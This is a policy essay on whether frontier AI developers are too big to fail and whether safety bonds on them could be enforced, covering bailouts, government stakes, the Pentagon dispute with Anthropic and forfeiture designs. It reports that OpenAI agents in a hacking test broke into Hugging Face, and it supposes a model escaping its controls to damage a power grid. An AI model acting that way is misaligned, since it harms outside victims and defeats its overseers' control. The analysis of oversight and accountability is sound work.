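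In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht agrees with Sacks that needing AI doesn't directly mean needing OpenAI. But he thinks OpenAI has become almost synonymous with the industry, and that its failure would break so many deals and frighten so many investors that it's hard to see how the other AI companies would survive.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose to nearly 60% after the launch of GPT-6 and then fell to the mid-30s, according to data relayed by Freedom Bunker. Customers disappointed by one developer spent more with another, as Sacks would have predicted. This was only a mild test, because a disappointing product is much less alarming than a bankruptcy.

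Forfeiting a safety bond would be unlikely, on its own, to bankrupt Anthropic. The company had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so losing a $4 billion bond would take about 3% of its money. The two-stage game described earlier assumed that each $1 billion taken raised the chance of failure by one percentage point, which capped the credible bond at $5 billion. If the true increase is a tenth of a point, the cap is $50 billion.

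Without revenue from customers, Anthropic's cash would cover its commitments for little more than a year. About half of the $900.9 billion it has committed falls due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year on average. Anthropic is therefore much more exposed to a loss of customers after a disaster than to the loss of a bond. OpenAI may be more exposed to both, since it had still not completed a large funding round in December 2026.

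### Could customers and the military switch?

Customers can't easily move all their money out of a large bank that is failing, because the bank has lent most of it out. An AI developer's customers mostly pay for what they use, and can switch to another provider without having to recover any savings first. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* describes Anthropic's charges as based on consumption.

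There is also good evidence that many customers can switch. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so its customers already adapt to a new model at least once or twice a year. On the developer platform Vercel, open models, which anyone can download and run, handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August.

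These figures probably overstate how easily a hospital or a bank could switch. The data on OpenAI's share come from OpenRouter, which people use because it lets them move between models. Vercel's customers are software developers, and nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform still went to Anthropic. A company that has built its claims processing around one model would have to test another before trusting it with the same work. More than half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, so if Anthropic failed, many of them would be testing at the same time. They would also need computing capacity, although much of it would be in data centers the failed developer no longer rented.

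The Pentagon has, at least formally, avoided relying on one AI supplier. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, after a dispute over the limits that Anthropic placed on military use of its models, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them but gave the military six months to do so. Officials evidently thought the military could replace Anthropic, but not immediately.

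A bankrupt developer would usually have those six months. American bankruptcy courts let a company keep operating while it reorganizes and take out new loans that rank ahead of its old debts. PG&E, for example, supplied electricity throughout its bankruptcy. A large bank can't safely do this because its depositors would leave as soon as it filed. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If most customers stayed, a bankrupt Anthropic could probably pay for the computers that served them, drop some of its future commitments and leave its suppliers to claim for the loss.

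### What China would gain

Officials are more likely to cite China than any of the other reasons for a rescue, because that argument leaves little room for weighing costs. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim for the opposing view, that if winning the AI race is existential, public money and bailouts "seem like the natural endpoint". According to Truthout, OpenAI's chief financial officer said the US government understood that AI was a "national strategic asset".

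China would gain little from an American developer's failure if the developer's customers and engineers moved to another American developer. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese company Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and that the research group Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind closed ones. Some customers of a failed American company would therefore choose a Chinese model, but many could already save money by switching, and a rescue would not change the price difference.

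Sacks's argument holds best for the first failure. In August 2025 he praised the competition among five American companies but added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). After Arthur Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms, prosecutors were more careful with KPMG. If two AI developers failed and a third broke a safety commitment, officials would have more reason to worry about losing it. His argument also assumes that the remaining companies are healthy. In a general crash, the survivors would probably be companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for AI research with advertising revenue.

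Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also rivals that would take its place, which complicates the argument further. Google owns shares in Anthropic, rents it computers and resells its models. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business, which develops its own frontier models, up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The payments come to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If Anthropic failed, SpaceX would gain customers and computing capacity but lose that income.

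### What would survive a bankruptcy

Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, argued that a technology company is really a group of talented people, and that its failure "usefully scatters them". He pointed to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and almost every employee threatened to leave for Microsoft.

The episode is weaker evidence for his argument than it seems. The employees stayed because the board gave in and Altman returned within days. They were also threatening to move together to one rich company that had offered to hire them. In a market crash, few companies would be hiring hundreds of AI researchers. Albergotti's argument is stronger if a single developer fails while its rivals are competing for staff.

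A developer's most valuable asset, its trained model, is in some ways easier to save than its staff. The model is a large file of numbers that another company could buy and run on suitable chips. But running it safely also takes people who know its weaknesses, and a buyer would need to keep some of them for months. The US government also reviews foreign purchases that affect national security, and would almost certainly block a Chinese buyer in a bankruptcy sale.

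Opinions differ more about data centers. Leicht thinks the economy could absorb them fairly easily, because many exist only as contracts and other companies could use those already built, whereas converting a closed car factory is expensive. He concedes that they would lose much of their value on paper. Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, compared AI chips to the aircraft of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. By November another airline had taken the first of three Spirit planes.

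The terms of Anthropic's chip deal suggest that lenders were less sure. If the senior lenders had been confident of reselling the equipment for what Anthropic owed, they would not have needed Broadcom's guarantee. AI chips also go out of date faster than aircraft. A crash that bankrupted a developer would probably also lower the price of its used chips, because its competitors would be buying fewer.

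Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies but would have the government protect the work the industry does. The government would turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud that researchers and others could use, and pay for AI research that companies had stopped funding. He says that any help a company does receive should give the public something in return, such as shares.

### Alphabet and the AI companies without other businesses

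None of the four claims makes it realistic that Alphabet would collapse after a forfeiture, because its other businesses could easily cover the loss. In late 2026, investors asked companies like Alphabet and Meta for only slightly more interest on new debt, while CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply. Anthropic, by contrast, gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI.

Alphabet could still argue that its services are hard to replace and threaten to stop offering them, but losing the bond would not force it to do so.

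Alphabet might also rescue Anthropic before the government had to. It already owns shares in the company and would lose a large customer if Anthropic failed. A private rescue would cost the public nothing, but it would leave fewer independent developers to replace the next one that failed. Antitrust officials might therefore have to choose between a bankruptcy and a merger they would normally oppose.

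### The value of seeming too big to fail

Leicht thinks OpenAI is unlikely to be bailed out but benefits if people think it could be. He gives three reasons they might think so. A president who takes pride in the stock market will not want an AI crash. OpenAI has made deals with so many companies and foreign governments that many powerful people want it to survive. AI is also valuable to the economy and national security, which makes it easy to confuse helping AI with helping OpenAI.

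The impression discourages officials from withdrawing favorable policies on matters such as data center permits, since they might be blamed for a crash. It also reassures investors and the partners whose money OpenAI needs. This supports the third premise of the argument against safety bonds, that companies and their lenders expect leniency in advance. But these benefits only give OpenAI a motive to encourage that belief, and they don't show that lenders hold it. Leicht thinks the remark about a backstop damaged the impression by forcing the White House to deny it.

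He also gives three reasons why a rescue would be hard to justify. First, governments save companies for their jobs or strategic value. OpenAI has far fewer employees than the carmakers the US rescued in 2008 and 2009, and although its strategic value is closer to Lockheed's in 1971, a crash would make people doubt that AI was as important as its supporters claimed. Second, the chips and data centers would find other uses. Third, AI is unpopular, so a politician who saved an AI company might lose votes at the next election.

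His argument about strategic value depends on why the company fails. If OpenAI runs out of money because customers don't want its products, few people will believe the country needs it. If a highly capable model breaks out of its controls and damages a power grid, everyone will see how powerful the technology is. The disaster would make the company less popular, but it might make the government more anxious to keep control of its models and the people who understood them.

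### Relief after a disaster

Trout's two conditions for charity hazard apply to this second situation. They are a catastrophe that forces the government to step in and an industry that it considers too important to lose. He thinks the first condition holds until somebody can rule out the risks that experts warn of. These include criminals using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI agents causing mass casualties or shutting down critical infrastructure, whether directed by a criminal or out of their operators' control. On the second condition, he points out that both the Biden and Trump administrations treated the industry as critical to the economy and national security.

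The first condition can be met even if the government doesn't care about the company, because the government will send emergency services and help the victims of a large disaster whoever caused it. If it never bills the company for that work, the company avoids part of the cost of its own carelessness. Trout therefore counts emergency containment and relief for victims as forms of charity, alongside the cheap loans and contracts mentioned earlier.

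A safety bond avoids some of this problem because the developer loses it even if the government pays for the entire cleanup. The money could go toward that cost. But the bond can't stop officials from helping the company afterwards, and Trout's second condition would lead them to do so.

The second condition is also less well established than Trout's wording suggests. He asks whether the government sees the industry as critical, and it plainly does. Sacks's answer was that an industry with five leading companies can be critical even if no single company is. A disaster would weaken that answer because it could damage all five. Trout compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which hurt the reputation of every American nuclear operator. He warns that a similar AI accident could make the whole industry shrink or collapse. Customers might then leave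 all the companies instead of moving from the one at fault to its rivals, and the government would have to consider helping the industry rather than a single company.

Trout calls a regulatory backlash and a bailout mutually exclusive only "to an extent". There are signs that a backlash would come from both parties. Horowitz, a conservative columnist, wrote in November 2026 that Republicans were leading the country toward another bailout, and recalled that the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party. On the left, Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* opposes rescuing the industry, and the AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* asks Congress to say so in advance.

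But public anger doesn't always stop a bailout. In September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion financial rescue that many voters hated. Share prices plunged the same day, and the House passed an amended version four days later. PERI, an economic research institute, argues that the Trump family's ties to the AI industry make a bailout more likely, whatever voters think.

### Punishing a company and keeping it open

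A government can punish a company and still keep it running, as happened after one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted. The regulator kept the undamaged reactor shut until 1985, which cost the owners years of income. In 1984 the company that had run the plant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over its leak testing. But the owners stayed in business, and their customers, insurers, other utilities and the state and federal governments helped pay for the roughly $1 billion cleanup. The backlash and the relief happened together because the public wanted the company to answer for the accident and also wanted the reactor cleaned up.

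The company itself was fined only $45,000 in the criminal case. A fine large enough to bankrupt it would have left fewer people to pay for the cleanup. After a disaster, an AI developer could make the same argument that Wyoming made for keeping Alpha's mines open.

So Trout's caveat is right about only some forms of charity. A backlash makes it hard for a government to give money to a company's owners or publicly forgive a bond, but not to send emergency teams, lend the company enough to keep its services running or let it keep its government contracts. A government could also satisfy both demands by canceling the owners' shares and keeping the staff, as the US government largely did with Continental Illinois.

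Public anger also depends on harm. PG&E's regulator suspended its $200 million fine even though the company had caused 85 deaths, and that decision got far less attention than the fire. A quiet waiver after a harmless breach would face even less scrutiny.

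## What the US government has signalled to AI developers since 2025

No US official is known to have had to decide whether to seize a frontier AI developer's safety bond. Developers and their lenders therefore have to judge whether the government would do so from how it has treated AI companies in other matters, and the evidence since 2025 is mixed. Officials have publicly ruled out a bailout, but the government has also bought stakes in dozens of companies and discussed taking shares in OpenAI. It has punished Anthropic severely, but over a contract dispute with the Pentagon, and Anthropic had broken no safety commitment.

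### The backstop affair

On October 17, 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. Altman replied that the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort" for anything sufficiently huge, and that he expected this to be true of AI. He added that he didn't want the government to write AI companies' insurance policies (transcript of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

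Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, went further on November 5, telling an interviewer that the government could provide a guarantee to help finance data center chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Altman. Friar soon retracted the remark on LinkedIn. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point that companies and the government must both help build industrial capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*.

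In a post on November 6, Altman followed up by writing that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. He added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* reports. He said his remark to Cowen was about a catastrophe that only a government could deal with, such as a criminal using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and not about a company that had built too many data centers.

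Altman therefore ruled out a rescue after a business failure but still expected the government to step in after an AI disaster. That expectation is the first of Trout's two conditions for charity hazard. Altman was not asking for leniency, since a government can clean up after a disaster and still make the company pay. But a safety bond matters most after such a disaster, when he expected public help.

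### OpenAI's requests for loans and tax credits

OpenAI had already asked the White House in writing for help. In March 2025 it called for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure. In an October 27 letter, it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and server makers. It also suggested grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment. According to Warren's earlier letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act for this, a 1950 law that lets the president support industries that national defense depends on.

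Altman said that helping the domestic supply chain was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", according to PYMNTS. A guarantee for a maker of electrical transformers would not repay OpenAI's lenders. But OpenAI needs what these manufacturers make, so helping them borrow more cheaply would probably lower OpenAI's costs. Warren objected that support for the whole industry would benefit OpenAI substantially because the company had promised to spend so much.

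The 35% tax credit would be worth about $4 billion on $11.4 billion of data center spending, as much as the bond in the earlier examples. It would not offset a forfeiture, because whoever built the data center would receive it whether or not a developer had broken a commitment. A loan program is easier to use as an offset. Lockheed needed an act of Congress to get its guarantee, but if a program already existed, an official who wanted to soften a forfeiture could approve an application sooner or on better terms.

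On November 18, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whether anyone had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company. The White House did not respond, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). In a letter dated January 28, 2026, she asked Altman for the dates and participants of any talks about loan guarantees, with answers due by February 13. No public reply is known.

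The administration's failure to answer Warren's letter is weak evidence of a hidden plan, since administrations often ignore letters from the other party. Warren was the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee when she wrote, and Democrats won the Senate in November 2026. A committee chair can seek subpoenas, so the same questions may be harder to ignore in 2027.

### Shares in dozens of companies

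In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had been promised but had not yet received, according to Truthout's *Has OpenAI Become “Too Big to Fail”?*. Many similar deals followed. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint counts 43 deals, including warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, and cites an estimate of around $30 billion spent.

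Most of the companies in the government's deals make chips, mine minerals or build quantum computers, and none of the published examples is a frontier AI developer. The deals still show how the government treats companies it considers strategic. Many combine shares with loans and supply agreements, which are also the tools an official would need to return a forfeited bond. Congress approved the bank investments of 2008, but an analyst at Cato told CBS News that it had not approved these deals. An administration that can make such deals without Congress could probably help an AI developer just as quickly.

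A 2025 deal with Lithium Americas, a mining company, resembles a waiver more closely. The Energy Department let it postpone payments on a government loan in return for warrants to buy 5% of the company. An agency could likewise postpone a $4 billion forfeiture of a safety bond in return for warrants. If the warrants were worth as much as the delay cost the public, the company would gain nothing overall. But warrants in a company that isn't publicly traded are hard to value, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the exchange was fair.

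*US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, which might pay dividends to American households. President Trump confirmed on June 5, 2026 that officials were considering the idea, and said the public would become "a partner with the companies". OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had been discussing it with the White House for more than a year. According to July reports described in Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, he had discussed offering 5% of OpenAI and wanted other leading developers to contribute similar stakes. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth $42.6 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies instead. There is no public sign that OpenAI and the government have agreed on terms.

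By December, Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) relays a report by Semafor that White House officials took the idea seriously. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia didn't need government aid. A week earlier, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. Trump had pressed for his return and said keeping him was essential to the US lead over China in AI. A developer's managers could conclude that the president might protect them from their own board if he thought them indispensable.

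### What a 5% owner loses by taking the bond

A government that owns shares in a developer bears part of the cost of any penalty it imposes on that developer. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and collected a $4 billion bond, and the company's value fell by $4 billion, the government's shares would lose $0.2 billion. It would still be $3.8 billion better off.

The share price may fall further if investors expect customers to leave or fear that the next model will need a longer review. A larger fall can cost the government more than the bond is worth. The table assumes that OpenAI is worth $852 billion before the forfeiture.

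| Fall in OpenAI's value because of the forfeiture | Loss on a 5% stake | Government's net gain from taking $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 5% | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | $4.3 billion | –$0.3 billion |
| 20% | $8.5 billion | –$4.5 billion |

The government breaks even on a forfeiture if the share price falls by about 9.4%. Falls of that size are common. According to Mint, a recent drop in Intel's shares cut the value of the government's stake from a peak of $61 billion to about $41 billion, though no regulator had penalized the company. Only the part of a fall caused by the forfeiture should count, because news of the breach would lower the share price even if the government waived the bond. An official who overlooked this might blame the forfeiture for the whole loss.

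The stake also lowers the largest bond that a government would credibly collect. In the two-stage game described earlier, a collapse would do $60 billion of damage to everyone else, and the limit was $5 billion. A government that owned $42.6 billion of shares would lose them too, so a collapse would cost $102.6 billion and the limit would drop to about $2.9 billion. An 11% stake would lower the limit to just below $2 billion, the bond needed to deter a breach worth $1 billion to the developer. The effect would be much smaller for a company with plenty of cash.

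The government's stake doesn't directly weaken the bond. The other owners would hold 95% of the company, so they would get 95% of the gain from skipping a test and bear 95% of the forfeiture. Deterrence weakens only if they expect the government to protect its investment.

Mukunda argues in *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* that if the government owned OpenAI shares, politicians would face pressure before every election to keep the share price up. He adds that OpenAI has a reason to offer the shares now because insurance is cheapest before you need it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* similarly argues that a government with shares has a direct incentive to step in with public money.

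A stake of $42.6 billion is about $125 for each American, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $12.50, which few voters would notice. But an investment can hurt politicians more than its size suggests. Mukunda recalls that Republicans campaigned in 2012 against the Obama administration's loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company that failed. The guarantee was for about $535 million, and the same loan office had also backed Tesla, which succeeded.

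OpenAI probably didn't offer the shares to escape a safety bond, since the shares were worth $42.6 billion and the bond would put only $4 billion at risk. Protection from bankruptcy or strict regulation would be worth far more to the company. A bond would become harder to enforce as a side effect.

Owning shares could also make a government stricter. An owner with voting rights can demand test results, and an owner who expects to hold the shares for decades has reason to fear a disaster. It is unknown whether OpenAI's donated shares would carry votes. Ownership would also expose the government to accusations of insider trading if it sold shares after an agency learned of a breach but before the public did. Trump gave that worry as his reason for hesitating over Nvidia.

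### The "national champions"

On November 15, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would soon name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The plan aimed to help American companies compete with Chinese ones to sell AI abroad. Chosen companies could receive faster export licenses, government help with their overseas operations and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

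The Commerce Department's announcement the next day was more modest. It selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms that include Microsoft and IBM, to sell packages of chips, models and software abroad. The selected groups get access to government support but no contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. It is unclear whether this is the list that The Wall Street Journal described, since it has only 19 lead companies, fewer than two dozen.

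The label would have little direct effect on a bond, because it doesn't promise to cover a developer's losses. A lender would be mistaken to rely on it for repayment. Its main effect may be on officials, since an agency that seized a company's bond would be declaring that the company had breached its safety commitments while another department was recommending it to foreign governments. However, a government can also withdraw faster licenses from a company that breaks its commitments, a penalty that doesn't threaten the company's survival.

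Ben Smith, the editor of Semafor, gives a different reason for the administration's support of the industry. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (2025), he reports an official's explanation that Trump became interested when he saw how much AI companies could invest. If that is right, a developer's best protection against losing a bond is its construction plans, and a $4 billion forfeiture would alarm the White House mainly if the developer said it would have to cancel data centers.

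### Promises not to rescue

The clearest statement against a rescue is still Sacks's post of November 6, 2025. He ruled out a bailout but wrote that the government wanted to make permits and power generation easier, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). The next day, unnamed officials said the administration was not considering a backstop and had no plans to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

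Lenders have reasons to discount these statements. A post on X binds nobody, and Sacks is no longer the White House adviser on AI. Officials made the promise when no AI developer was about to fail, so they gave up nothing by refusing bailouts. Kydland and Prescott argue that such a promise is weak evidence of what the same officials would do in a crisis. Sacks also spoke only of bailouts, so an agency could waive a bond for a solvent developer without breaking his promise.

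Campaigners have tried to make a rescue politically damaging. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the Obama administration suffered for years because people thought it had rescued bankers and held nobody accountable, and they urge Democrats not to rescue the AI industry. House Democrats' draft resolution of October 2026 takes the same position, and the party will control both chambers from January 2027. This makes it harder for an AI company to get money that Congress must approve, as Lockheed did.

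A resolution would not change the law, though, and a later Congress could ignore it in an emergency. A statute that took away an agency's power to help, like the one that kept regulators from rescuing Silicon Valley Bank's owners, would be a stronger signal. No comparable law restricts government help for AI developers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems. It bars a company from certain defense work and can force other contractors to stop using its products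 in their defense work.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different preliminary results. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had illegally retaliated against it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to the financial harm to one company.

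The affair counts against the simplest version of the too-big-to-fail argument, that the government never hurts a company it needs. Officials were willing to damage one of the country's leading developers while the military still depended on its models, and an appeals court let part of the damage stand.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is much weaker evidence about safety enforcement, because the Pentagon punished the company for keeping restrictions on its models, whereas a regulator would take a safety bond because a developer had dropped one. Officials were also severe because Anthropic had defied them and they wanted other suppliers to see the consequences. A developer that quietly skips a test does not defy officials in that way, and its release might even please a government that wants the newest model.

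If leniency depends on good relations with the government, the same bond will deter some developers and not others. Suppose two developers have each posted a $4 billion bond, and each would save $1 billion by skipping a required test. If they skip it, there is a 50% chance that someone proves the breach. A developer on bad terms with the government expects a 20% chance of a waiver, so its expected loss is $1.6 billion and it will run the test. A developer on good terms expects a 70% chance of a waiver, so its expected loss is only $0.6 billion and it will skip the test. Cooperating with the government on matters unrelated to safety has reduced the second developer's expected loss by $1 billion.

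The government's harshness may also make a later forfeiture harder to defend in court. A developer that had quarreled with the White House could argue that the agency was taking its bond in retaliation, and could cite Judge Lin's ruling. The agency would have a good answer if it could point to past cases in which it took bonds from friendly and unfriendly developers alike.

The punishment eased in some respects. Lenders agreed in October to finance $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic, and The Wall Street Journal included the company in its list of expected champions eight months after the designation.

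### Models held back in June 2026

The government's actions in June 2026 come closer to enforcing safety. According to ARI, the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos class, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Mukunda describes the restriction on Anthropic as a decision to cut off foreign users. The French prime minister cited it as a reason not to depend on American suppliers, so the government accepted some damage to the exports it was trying to promote.

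A developer could reasonably infer that the government will delay a model it is worried about, whatever the cost to the company. But delaying a release is an easier decision than seizing a safety bond, because the official acts before any harm occurs, the company keeps its bond, and everyone can call the delay temporary. The prospect of a delay also gives a developer little evidence about the penalty for releasing a model without authorization.

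No rule specified in advance what would trigger the restrictions. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme and argues that penalties should not depend on political whims. A bond deters a particular breach only if the developer can connect the loss to that breach. Restrictions imposed without published criteria may make developers more careful in general, or may only lead them to stay in touch with the White House.

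### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of their hacking ability. The research group METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack was a serious failure of control at a leading developer, and it had an identifiable victim.

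The publicly known official response to the Hugging Face breach consists of investigations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. That inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, so it wasn't simply a reaction to the breach. By early October no agency had announced a fine or a charge over the incident. The most costly known consequence was OpenAI's own decision to pause some training for two weeks.

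The lack of a fine doesn't yet show leniency. Investigations of large companies often take years, and Boeing's first agreement with prosecutors came more than two years after the first 737 MAX crash. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intent, and prosecutors would have trouble proving that OpenAI intended its agents to attack an outside company. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on unfair or deceptive conduct, but it can impose an order and fine the company for breaking it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

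The Facebook case is the best American precedent for collecting from a giant technology company that broke a commitment. Facebook made a written promise, broke it and paid, which is the same sequence a safety bond would follow. But it earned more than $18 billion in 2019 even after the fine, and nobody thought the fine would endanger it. If the FTC now obtained an order against OpenAI over how it contains its agents, a second break-in would be a clearer test than the first.

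### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

Neither the government nor anyone else can sue a company for breaking the accord itself, and no company put up money. The FTC could perhaps argue that a company deceived its customers if it advertised the audits and then skipped them, as the agency has done with broken privacy promises. The case would be about advertising, and would normally lead to an order before any fine.

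The accord is a mild signal to developers that the government will be lenient about future commitments. Less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the administration chose a form of commitment that carries no penalty. The accord might still help a later bond, because its promises name an auditor and a committee whose records could prove a breach. Congress could also add financial penalties to those promises without creating new duties.

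### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has gone furthest in putting AI developers' money at risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, not far below the $2 billion bond in the first example. The Commission has also collected large sums from American technology companies under other laws. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 despite President Trump's threat of tariffs over such penalties.

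The EU has less to lose than Washington from punishing an American developer. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, would be a harder case because France's public investment bank owns some of its shares. France could lobby Brussels, but the Commission would impose the fine and the French bank would bear the loss, so the enforcer would not be the owner. Separating the two would also help an American bond. The EU has also relaxed rules before they took effect. In July 2026 it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

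Britain had no law on frontier AI safety as of September 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers, so officials have no statutory penalty to enforce or waive.

China shows that a government can own part of its leading technology companies and still treat them severely. State-linked investors hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which both develop large AI models. In 2021, before the state-linked investment in its subsidiary, Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. The investigation began two months after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. As with Anthropic, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the severity was punishment for defiance rather than for the offense itself.

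## Ways to keep forfeiture enforceable when the firm must keep running

A government that needs a developer to keep running can still design a safety bond that it would be willing to collect. It can change who decides on the forfeiture, who receives the money, who bears the loss and what happens to the company's services. In the worked game, the government collects no bond above $5 billion, because it values keeping its word at $3 billion and each $1 billion it takes does $0.6 billion of expected damage. A design can make larger bonds credible by raising the value of keeping its word or by reducing the damage per $1 billion collected. The game and the adjustments to its figures below are invented.

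### Cash that no official has to ask for

One option is to make the cash deposit described earlier a condition of the developer's license or contract. The independent trustee must pay as soon as an outside body finds a breach, so forfeiture does not depend on an official claiming the money.

Banks already sell a similar product, the standby letter of credit. The bank must pay when it receives the documents named in the letter, such as a signed statement that a builder has defaulted, even if the builder denies it. American courts stop such payments only in narrow cases such as fraud. For a safety bond, the required document could be a signed finding from an auditor.

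In AI Frontiers' scheme for catastrophe bonds, money could go into escrow as soon as someone detects a specified technical failure, with the final payment made after a court confirms liability. A safety bond built this way would take the money from the developer before the developer had time to lobby. However, the court case could last for years, and a new administration might drop it.

The government can also put pressure on whoever makes the finding. Allen recommends that governments license independent verification organizations to check AI companies against auditable standards. But a government can pressure these verifiers by threatening to withdraw their licenses, and developers that hire their own verifiers can threaten to replace them. An agency could reduce the pressure from developers by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a levy on all developers.

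Automatic payment also makes mistakes expensive. If an auditor has a 2% chance each year of wrongly finding a breach, a careful developer with a $4 billion bond would lose an average of $80 million a year. Developers would therefore demand a right of appeal, which would give both sides more time to negotiate.

A determined government could take the money back by passing a law. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar problem that would arise if the United States placed resources in escrow to convince other countries that it will limit its use of powerful AI. An aggressive United States might be able to steal them back, though whoever controlled the escrow might be able to destroy them first. Congress would find a foreign trustee harder to command than an American one, but a foreign trustee that depends on dollar payments would probably still give in.

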